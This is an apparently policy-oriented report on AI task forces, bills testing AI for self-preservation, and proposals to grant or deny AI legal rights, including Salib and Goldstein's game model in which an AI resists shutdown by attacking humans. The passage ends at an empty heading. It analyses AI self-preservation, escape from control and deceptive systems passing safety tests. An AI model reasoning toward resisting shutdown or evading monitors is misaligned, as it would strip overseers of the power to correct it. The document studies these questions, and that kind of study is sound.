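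Congress has occasionally let a commission's findings take effect without a further vote. Under a 1990 law, a commission drew up lists of military bases to close, and the closures went ahead unless the president rejected the list or Congress voted it down. This worked because every member wanted to protect the base at home, and none had to vote to close it. An AI task force's recommendations could also take effect automatically, but none of the bodies in Rowell's comparison could impose a rule. An advisory board attached to a regulator, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would at least advise officials who could act.

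### How many study bills pass

VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, counted 888 AI bills in state legislatures from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 169 called for a study or created a body such as a task force or commission. Legislatures passed 36 of the 169, or 21 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the other AI bills. Those 36 made up a quarter of the AI bills that passed.

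Their share has probably fallen since. At least four of the 16 measures from 2025 became law, in Guam, Maryland, Mississippi and West Virginia. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 in the first half of 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the older count includes one-off studies and Rowell's covers only advisory bodies. Even so, states now seem to regulate AI much more often than they commission studies of it.

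A study bill can also fail because the legislature already has another way to study AI. Kansas HB 2592, which would have created a statutory task force, died in committee in February 2026. Kansas legislators already had an informal AI task force, and the committee discussed how the two would relate.

### Sherman's bill to monitor AI for self-preservation

The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, proposed by Congressman Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology instead of convening a panel. The bill addresses the possibility that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than human misuse of it. Researchers would also look for systems that copy themselves. His office says he consulted Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sherman considers a pause in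 AI research unlikely, so his bill assumes that development will continue.

Researchers can test for some of these traits more easily than others. Telling a model to shut down can reveal self-preservation. To test for self-replication, researchers can give a model access to a copy of its own weights and an empty server. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one.

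Reliable tests for self-preservation would make both the Kill Switch Act and the Sanders and Casar ban more workable. If a company disputed the government's results, a court could judge them against a published federal method.

Sherman's office describes grants and research but doesn't mention requiring companies to hand over their models. The programme would presumably depend on voluntary access, which CAISI already has from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sherman speaks of spending "a few million" dollars, which Congress would have to provide separately because authorizing a programme doesn't fund it. He exaggerates when he says that virtually nobody is working on catastrophic risks. METR and CAISI both test advanced models, though the companies spend far more on making models more capable.

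### The House task force and its 89 recommendations

House leaders created their AI task force in February 2024, with Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its members met more than 100 experts and published their report on 17 December 2024. They admitted leaving several subjects largely unexplored, including antitrust, critical infrastructure and international cooperation, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024).

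Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the report and a similar Senate document "a strong indicator" of "real legislative movement" in 2025, MacKenzie reported. Obernolte was more cautious and spoke of "incrementalism", meaning that Congress should deal with AI one piece at a time.

Carson's prediction was mostly wrong. By February 2026, Steptoe's list of selected federal AI bills included only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. The task force had discussed faked content, but the Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill two weeks before the report appeared, so the report deserves little credit. Congress may have enacted other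 recommendations as part of larger bills, such as the annual defence act. Obernolte's own bill for a national AI research resource had been introduced but had not advanced.

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June 2026, almost 18 months after the report and 28 months after the House created the task force. They later split up the bill, and in September Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he told an industry conference, according to Saxena.

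### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed its AI law before its new task force had studied the subject. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed SB 24-205, which required companies to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance. It was due to take effect in February 2026. Technology companies complained about the disclosures it required, and the task force spent most of its time on how to amend the law.

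The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) makes only one general recommendation, that policymakers and interest groups should keep talking. It sorts the proposed amendments by how much the members agreed on each. A few minor changes had general support. On seven major issues, the members disagreed so firmly that they made no substantive recommendation.

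Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law and chaired the task force, wrote a bill to fix the law but killed the bill when few participants supported it. The legislature also failed to settle the dispute in a special session in August 2025 and instead postponed the law until 30 June 2026.

In October 2025 Polis called together a smaller working group of business, education and consumer advocates, who met in private. On 17 March 2026 he announced that they had unanimously agreed on a plan. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes the plan as a single framework with rules on notices, appeals, liability and enforcement.

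The legislature adopted most of the framework as SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May, about seven months after he convened the group. Legislators changed the framework by giving companies 60 days instead of 90 to correct a violation and by voiding contract terms that shift liability for discrimination from one company to another. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

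The 2025 task force accurately identified the main disputes but settled none of them. The new law, as summarized in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), resolved at least six of the task force's seven hardest issues.

| Issue the task force couldn't settle in 2025 | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|
| How much AI must contribute to a decision before the law applies | It must "materially influence" the decision, which excludes trivial and clerical uses |
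| Whether companies owe consumers a duty of care | Drops the duty |
| Whether companies may correct a violation before the state acts | Allows 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |
| How far to protect trade secrets | Requires no disclosure of source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| A consumer's right to appeal | Gives a right to human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| The attorney general's power to make rules | Requires rules on notices after an unfavourable decision and allows others |

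### Delay and knowledge

Critics usually object that task forces let legislators postpone a decision while AI systems change. Models do change faster than task forces report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and OpenAI released Astra 86 days later, on 3 September. At that pace, companies would release another four to six major models in the 12 to 18 months before a task force reported. The government suspended Fable and restored it within 18 days, while Colorado's task force met roughly once a month.

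How quickly a task force's report goes out of date depends on the question it answers. A report on which models can write working exploit code might be out of date before it is published. Advice on what to tell rejected job applicants would stay useful for longer, because they need much the same explanation whichever model read the application. Legislatures would do better to give task forces questions of this second kind and leave the testing of new models to permanent bodies such as CAISI.

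In both Washington and Colorado, most of the delay came after the task force reported. The House task force took ten months to report, and its leaders took almost 18 more to produce a draft bill. Colorado's task force reported about five months after its first meeting, and the new law came 15 months after that.

The House task force also did not delay much legislation that would otherwise have passed. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to VCU RISE. The objection about delay is stronger in Colorado, where residents will have waited 11 months longer than the 2024 law promised and will get weaker protection. But Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed that law, so the legislature might well have postponed it even without a task force.

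Supporters argue that task forces give legislatures the knowledge to write workable laws. Colorado's experience partly supports this argument. Rodriguez told CBS News that his first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe "a little bit ahead of my time". A task force in 2023 might have shown him which parts companies would fight.

But the task force had already listed the disputes by 2025, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, sat on both the task force and the working group, and both bodies heard from business and civil rights advocates. The working group was smaller, met in private and had a deadline that mattered, since the old law would take effect in June if nobody agreed on a new one. A legislature could create the same pressure deliberately by passing a rule with a delayed start and appointing a task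 force to improve it in the meantime.

In Congress, the leading members already had expertise. Obernolte, for example, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. The task force may have taught its other members more, but that is hard to measure.

In California, expert advice shaped a law. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts to study the most advanced AI models. They reported in June 2025 and recommended more transparency from developers and a system for reporting serious incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

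Obernolte and Trahan's draft defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would replace California's safety rules for frontier models with federal ones for three years, or longer if Congress renewed it.

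## What civil rights without the vote would give an AI system

The idea of giving AI systems civil rights but not the vote relies on an old distinction in American law. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right as white citizens "to make and enforce contracts, to sue, be parties, and give evidence", and to inherit, buy, lease, sell and hold property. The Act left out voting. James Wilson, the Iowa Republican who managed the bill in the House, explained that suffrage was a political right, which the states controlled. The Constitution did not protect Black men's right to vote until the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870.

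The Act is useful here only as a list of rights. It secured for human beings rights that slavery and the Black Codes had denied them. Asking what each right would do for an AI system does not imply that the two cases are morally alike.

Corporations already have most of these rights, though they testify only through their officers and employees. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) gives the Whanganui River in New Zealand as another example of a nonhuman legal person, and concludes that there are no agreed conditions for becoming one. The river acts through human guardians and a corporation through its directors, whereas an AI system with the same rights could decide for itself what to sign and whom to sue.

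### The rights in the 1866 list

Software already makes contracts, but only on someone else's behalf. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a British Columbia tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

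If AI systems could contract in their own names, an argument like Air Canada's might succeed. An AI system could rent servers, hire people, choose its customers and turn down work, so its developer could no longer decide whom it worked for. A customer it let down would have a claim against the AI system itself, but could recover only as much as the system owned. Congress could make the developer guarantee the system's contracts, but the developer would then want a veto over them, which would leave the system little independence.

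The right to sue would let an AI system enforce its contracts, claim damages from someone who tampered with it, or ask a court to stop a shutdown. A party that can sue can normally also be sued, so people harmed by an AI system could sue it as well as its developer. They would be worse off if the law released the developer from liability in exchange. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost of an AI system's lawsuits, because court fees cover only a small part of what a case costs and the system could write thousands of complaints a day. Corporations must appear in federal court through a licensed lawyer, and applying the same rule to AI systems would slow their filings.

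The right to give evidence mattered in 1866 because several states barred Black witnesses from testifying against white people. Courts already see the output of AI systems, usually with a human witness to explain its origin. If the system could testify itself, lawyers could put the same question to a thousand copies and compare the answers, which they can't do with a person. But an oath works partly because a lying witness can go to prison, and there is no obvious equivalent for software. An AI's false evidence would harm whoever lost the case because of it. Users might also confide less in an assistant that could testify against them, although courts can already order companies to hand over records of conversations.

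Property rights would make the most difference. An AI system could save its earnings, buy the servers it ran on and perhaps buy its own weights, after which its developer would no longer own it. It could also own a patent, as corporations do, although a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be named as an inventor. The system could use its property to compensate people it harmed, but a badly run system might own almost nothing when it caused an accident. Requiring developers to carry insurance would solve that problem, and Congress could do that without giving AI systems any rights.

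A system that never died could also accumulate great wealth. A million dollars that grew at 5 per cent a year after inflation would be worth about $131.5 million after a century. Corporations can last as long, but their money eventually reaches human beings because shareholders own them, whereas an AI system that had bought itself would have no owner.

An AI system might get some of these rights without a new law. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern to put an AI system in charge of a limited liability company, which can already own property and sue. Whether a company could continue without any human members is disputed, and many state laws dissolve one that has none.

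### Due process and continued existence

The rights above mostly concern the system's dealings with people and companies. Due process would require the government to give it notice and a fair hearing before taking its property or liberty. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how far extra safeguards would reduce it. An AI system with this right could demand to see the evidence behind a shutdown order, so officials would have to act somewhat more slowly and less secretly.

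Due process doesn't bind private companies, so it wouldn't stop a developer from deleting its own model, but a right to continued existence could. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest that this right might include protection from permanent deletion and a right to keep a single, persistent identity. They also mention a right to the energy an AI system needs, but don't necessarily endorse it. Preserving a model costs much less than running it. At ordinary cloud prices, storing a terabyte of weights costs a few hundred dollars a year, while running a large model takes many expensive chips. Anthropic has already promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

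These stronger rights are harder to justify as a convenience, since even corporations don't have a right to exist forever. Supporters usually appeal to a quality of the AI system itself, such as an ability to suffer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes an essay in which Judge Katherine Forrest suggested that evidence of sentience might oblige the law to consider rights like those of humans, or protections like those of animals. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) that machines aren't the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them. This may be correct about moral rights, but it doesn't settle what the law may do, because the law already gives rights to corporations, which feel nothing.

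### Model, copy or account

A bill that gave rights to "an AI system" would also have to say what counts as one. A popular chatbot may run on a single set of weights, copied onto thousands of machines, and hold millions of conversations at once. It may also remember each customer and behave differently in each account.

If the model is the legal person, there is only one person across all its conversations, and a promise made in any of them could bind it in the others. Someone it harmed could sue it for everything it owned. But the same model might act for both the buyer and the seller of a house, and would then be making a contract with itself.

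Treating each running copy as a person avoids this but creates legal persons that exist for only minutes. Nobody could sue a copy that had ended with its conversation, and if copies had a right to continued existence, closing a browser window might violate it. The developer would also control how many legal persons there were in the country.

An account is easier to identify, because it has a name, a history and perhaps a balance. But if a company moved an account from one model to its successor, a court would have to decide whether the new model owed the old one's debts. A person could also open a hundred accounts and sign risky contracts through one that had no money.

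Writers on AI rights have mostly left the problem open. Alexander and Simon think that no current language model has the persistent identity needed to hold it responsible for its promises. They expect fewer difficulties with a robot that doesn't share its memory or processor with another system and can't be backed up. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. That reasonably describes their strategy, but a court would need to know whether the goals were identical. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been legal persons, the company could have had one defendant to sue or more than a thousand, depending on the answer.

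The most workable answer is probably a public register. Each entry would have its own assets, insurance and human contact, and only registered entities would have rights. A legislature could then limit how many entries one developer controlled. A registered entity would be very similar to a company, and it would matter much less which software was "really" the person.

### Influence on elections

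AI systems without the vote could still take part in politics by donating to candidates. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election. If the law counted 1,000 copies of a model as individuals, together they could give one candidate $3.5 million for the primary and another $3.5 million for the general election. *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) struck down the overall cap on an individual's donations to all federal candidates, so the copies could give this much in every federal race they could afford.

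Existing rules would restrict political contributions by AI systems. Federal law bars contributions by individuals who are neither American nationals nor permanent residents, so a rights bill that didn't mention citizenship might leave AI systems unable to give. (The 1866 Act addressed citizenship first, declaring most people born in the United States to be citizens.) It is also illegal to give in another person's name, so a company couldn't legally give each copy of an AI system $3,500 to contribute, but this rule wouldn't stop copies from contributing money they had earned themselves.

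If the law treated AI systems as corporations, they could not give directly to federal candidates. But under *Citizens United* (2010), corporations may spend unlimited amounts on their own advertisements for or against a candidate. A rich AI system could do the same. It could also hire lobbyists, fund research institutes and pay people to knock on doors, and most of this would require only a bank account and the right to make contracts.

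Congress could forbid AI systems to contribute to campaigns, or count all copies under common control as one donor. A ban on independent spending would be harder to defend, because the Supreme Court has protected corporate speech partly to serve the public's interest in hearing it.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for contract rights

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want to give AI systems rights in order to protect people. Their argument concerns future systems of roughly human ability that can plan, have goals their owners didn't intend, and are capable enough to have some chance of escaping human control. It doesn't depend on whether those systems are conscious.

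The owner of such a system has good reason to turn it off or retrain it, because a replacement with better goals would be worth more. The system can foresee this, so it has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks (tries to disable the other permanently) or leaves the other alone. Each cell below lists the AI's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

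| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

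A right not to be deleted might seem the natural remedy. Salib and Goldstein model it as a promise to exploit the AI less harshly. Suppose humans put the AI to work and leave it *x* of the 5,000 that they would otherwise have taken. The AI will obey only if *x* is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans will prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. So *x* has to satisfy

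1,000 < *x* < 2,000

and the authors choose 1,500. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, *x* would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. The remedy is fragile. It also isn't very believable, because everything the AI keeps comes out of human pockets, and the AI would expect people to break the promise when it became expensive.

Contracts can make both sides richer. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to spend on its own goals. Without a court to enforce the deal, whoever delivered first could be cheated, so neither would start. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 units from an enforced trade, and they can trade again the next day. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have seized by attacking. The game then looks like this:

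| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | Over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who damaged it, or its customers could threaten it. Courts could enforce small contracts between humans and the AI, but not necessarily a peace treaty, because a successful attack by either side might leave no court to enforce it.

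Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence about human conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomized trial, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. This evidence is about people, who can't copy themselves and have broadly similar abilities. Even among people, heavy trade between Europe's great powers didn't prevent them from going to war in 1914.

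The payoffs also support a weaker conclusion than the authors draw. Contract rights would make peace possible, but each side would still need some reason to trust the other. In the second table, a side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but by attacking if it expects an attack, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. When long-run trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice if the chance of being attacked is below about 83 per cent. When trade is worth only 5,100, that chance has to be below about 9 per cent.

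Impatience is another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), and this beats an attack only if

3 ÷ (1 − δ) > 5,000

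which requires δ to be above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a gain next year would have to be worth at least 80 per cent of the same gain today. With one a week, the figure rises to 97 per cent. Below those levels, no number of trades is enough. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within months would be very impatient, so the argument works best with frequent trade and rights that look likely to last.

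People must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that they will. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, faster than her accountant, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she does better to pay the accountant $300. An AI that was better than people at everything could likewise gain by hiring them for the tasks that would waste most of its time. The principle shows that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that the AI would gain more by hiring people than by taking their land and electricity.

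### Hoel and Aguirre's "rights monster"

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until people lost control to machines. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

They argue that human-style rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad, and that current neural networks are unlikely to have any consciousness because of how they are built. They add that even a conscious system might have the wrong kind of consciousness, since the leading systems increasingly work as swarms. This is a good objection to human-style rights for today's models, but it doesn't apply to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would give AI systems the rights of a company whether or not they felt anything.

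The rest of the paper responds to that proposal more directly. Hoel and Aguirre are most worried about corporations run only by machines, and they report that Delaware is exploring something like a single-member company whose only manager would be an AI agent. They would require a human to control every AI system. They would also register AI systems and make their decisions readable in court, so that nobody could use one to avoid liability.

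The history of corporate rights gives the slippery slope argument some support. American corporations began with rights to own property and sue, and over two centuries the courts added protection for political spending. But corporations still can't vote, so rights can expand without reaching the vote. Legislatures could also write limits into a new legal status for AI systems from the start, which is easier than withdrawing rights from rich companies later.

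The disagreement is about what AI systems would do with their earnings. In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade makes an attack less attractive because there is more to lose, while the benefits of attacking stay the same. But if an AI system spent its profits on computing power and security, its chance of winning would rise with every trade. People who noticed this might strike first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would not solve every problem and is meant for systems too weak to overpower humanity reliably. A legislature that adopted it would need to know when a system was becoming too strong for it, and nobody yet has a dependable way to measure this.

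Hoel and Aguirre's requirement of human control may also prevent the peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for, because an AI has little reason to rely on contracts if a human can cancel any of them. This drawback is small for systems that people can still control, because people don't need to bargain with them. That is a strong reason not to grant such rights now.

### Whether rights would forbid an off-switch

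Several well-known people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, have warned that rights would make it harder to turn off a dangerous AI system. Alexander and Simon argue that American law could give AI systems rights and still allow people to turn them off. They don't want rights for current language models, and they don't advocate building systems that would deserve them.

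The argument depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. A suspended system loses some liberty but still exists if the government saves its weights and current state. American law already allows the government to restrict people's liberty to protect others, by quarantining them or involuntarily committing those with dangerous mental illnesses, provided it follows a fair procedure. A suspended AI system would arguably suffer less than a person in quarantine, because it wouldn't experience the confinement or grow older.

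Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure in which a trusted AI system without rights would monitor the others and suspend any that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the suspended system. A representative, whom the system could have chosen in advance, would speak for it. The government would have to justify continuing the suspension at regular reviews, perhaps by showing that no new safety technique could fix the problem. The system could be deleted only after a trial, as something like a death penalty.

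The legal part of this argument is convincing. Courts let the government act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed health inspectors to seize and destroy spoiled poultry before the owner had a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act could probably survive a rights law if the Act were changed modestly, for example by giving each order an expiry date and the system's representative a right of appeal.

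Suspension would do more harm than Alexander and Simon suggest if the system also had contract and property rights. They write that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, but one that ran a business could lose its customers within days, and the people it had promised to work for would also lose out. The counting problem also applies here, because if each running copy were a person, the government would have to save the state of every conversation as well as the weights.

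The monitoring system would also make mistakes. Alexander and Simon admit that predicting which AI persons are dangerous may be the most controversial part of their plan. Their list of possible conditions for personhood includes a robust tendency to act morally, so the most dangerous systems shouldn't qualify. But a deceptive system might pass a test of this, and it would then have a lawyer to represent it.

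They say an AI system with only corporate rights is the easier case because a state can dissolve any corporation it creates, but the state usually needs legal grounds and a court's approval to force a dissolution. Dissolution also cancels only the company's legal status, so the AI system could keep running on a rented server. A corporate-rights bill would therefore need its own shutdown clause.

Alexander and Simon also hope a guarantee against deletion would make AI systems more willing to accept an off-switch, because they would lose less by being turned off. Salib and Goldstein's objection to protections alone applies here, because the guarantee helps only if the system believes people will honour it for years after the system stops being useful to them.

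### An imagined bill to deactivate conscious AI

American legislatures have taken up bills to deny AI systems legal personhood but apparently none to give them rights, so the closest thing to a detailed example of a rights law is fictional. A teaching exercise in a Vanderbilt University library collection is set in the United States in the 2060s, when some AI systems seem to be conscious. New York City has passed an "Act Affirming Extension of Human Rights to Conscious Artificial Intelligence", and two rival bills in Congress address the issue.

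The *Artificial Intelligence Securitization Act*, with two fictional Republican sponsors, would outlaw conscious AI. Deliberately building a conscious system could bring seven years in prison and a fine of $50 million plus the damage to the public, but a developer who followed the rules and built one by accident would commit no crime. Owners would have to report any conscious system to a new agency in the Justice Department, then alter it within 90 days to make it no longer conscious. If they couldn't, the agency would deactivate it and pay them its market value. The military could apply for exemptions, normally in secret.

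The bill's findings describe only the alleged results of the New York act, which are that conscious AI systems there have become more likely to change jobs, demand more resources for themselves and neglect the work they are best at. The sponsors blame them for unemployment and unrest, and put the cost at 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of national output a year, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 per cent for replacing every conscious system. The figures are invented, so they are not evidence. But one would expect workers who can make contracts and own property to change jobs and ask for more, and it is plausible that employers would be the first to complain.

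The rival "AI Protection Act", with two fictional Democratic sponsors, would protect conscious systems without making them independent. Anyone who maliciously deactivated, tortured or unlawfully confined one could face a $20,000 fine and three years in prison, compared with five years for similar cruelty to a protected animal. People would need a licence to operate a conscious system, and the federal workplace safety agency would set standards for its working conditions. The system could not own anything, and the Justice Department would go to court in its place. The bill would also spend another $8 billion a year on retraining and supporting people who had lost their jobs.

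Both bills leave an agency to decide which systems are conscious, and neither provides a test. Under the first bill, a mistake could destroy a being that could suffer, and under the second it could send someone to prison for switching off a machine that isn't conscious. The first bill's compensation clause pays the AI's owner, which also shows how little legal standing the bill gives a conscious AI.

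### Europe's "electronic persons"

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on robots and civil law. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had drafted it. Parliament asked the European Commission to study ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

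The purpose was to compensate victims when nobody could trace an accident to a human mistake. But an electronic person would need money to pay them, and somebody would have to provide it. If manufacturers had to pay into a fund or buy insurance, victims could claim from the fund or insurer directly. Making the robot a person would then add nothing for victims, and it could give the manufacturer an excuse.

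In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and relied too much on science fiction. A robot couldn't have the status of a natural person, they wrote, because it would then have human rights such as dignity and citizenship. It couldn't have the status of a company either, because a company has people who run it. The second argument is weaker, since a legislature could require that people run an electronic person too, although this would remove most of the reason for creating one.

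The Commission did not take up the proposal, and an expert group advising it on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality. The Parliament then changed its position. In October 2020 it stated in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The EU chose to extend ordinary product liability instead. Under a directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer can be liable when a defect injures someone.

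## State laws that deny AI legal personhood

Four American states have gone further than Europe and passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. The first sponsors mostly worried about animals and rivers gaining personhood, and included AI in a longer list of things to exclude. Newer bills focus on AI, and some would also declare that no AI system is conscious.

### The four laws in force

Representative Tammy Nichols, an Idaho Republican, introduced the first bill in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably covered human beings and corporations. She soon introduced a new version, HB 720, which covered only "nonhuman animals" and protected companies (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). The House passed it 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March.

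Nichols told a House committee that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans and that her bill was "proactive". The farm industry had raised the subject with her because it feared that livestock could be given rights. Her examples included an orangutan that had been granted personhood in another country before it came to Florida, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots would have had workers' rights. Liebman considers such stories misleading and describes the campaign as a moral panic.

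As introduced in 2023, North Dakota's HB 1361 was the broadest of the four. It would have denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", even to corporations and government bodies. The legislature narrowed it to a general definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes. The sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, said that nobody could have anticipated how far AI had expanded in the past year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Bloomberg Law's later *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government.

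Utah's HB 249 bars any governmental entity, including the courts and the legislature, from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, land, weather and eight other categories. Representative Walt Brooks got the idea for the bill from a constituent. Most of the opposition came from people who wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. The House passed the bill 58 to 11, the Senate passed it 19 to 6 without debate, and the governor signed it on 20 March 2024. Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the Idaho and Utah laws. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

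Republicans Michele Reneau, a state representative, and Mark Pody, a state senator, sponsored Tennessee's law. Their original bill would have defined a "natural person" as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate replaced the text on 6 April 2026 with a single rule that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* lists final votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The law firm Orrick dates the law to 23 April.

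Idaho and Utah forbid the state to grant AI personhood, while North Dakota and Tennessee only define "person" to exclude AI. The difference would matter if a legislature wanted to give AI systems one limited power, such as holding money to pay for accidents. Tennessee could grant that power without calling the system a person. Utah defines personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another legal person, so a court might have to decide whether granting one right amounts to granting personhood. A careful legislature would amend the older personhood law when it granted the new power.

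### Bills in other states

The Regulatory Review counts nine states and AI Frontiers counts twelve, but both totals include bills that never became law. The Regulatory Review's nine are the four states above plus Oklahoma, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Its count is older and still lists Tennessee's bill as pending. AI Frontiers' count, published in September 2026, includes every bill since 2022, among them Wisconsin's AB 959, which would have barred AI systems from marrying. *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) also names Pennsylvania. Liebman counts only Idaho and Utah. He doesn't regard North Dakota's definition as a ban, and his article appeared the same month as Tennessee's law.

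Oklahoma came close to becoming the fifth state with such a law. Its House passed Republican Cody Maynard's HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 1 April, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026). The last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) is "General Order" on 21 April, which normally means a bill is ready for the full chamber to consider, but no Senate vote followed. Maynard hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), but he can run only eight bills a year.

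Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's eleven categories word for word. After the city of Everett voted to give the Snohomish River legal rights, Representative Hunter Abell sponsored the Washington bill in response to what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". Missouri legislators also introduced bills that deal only with AI and closely resemble Ohio's. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* summarizes one of these, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act".

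Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Lexington Democrat, plans a Kentucky bill for 2027 that would confirm that AI isn't a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. She announced it after AI Frontiers published its count.

### House Bill 469, clause by clause

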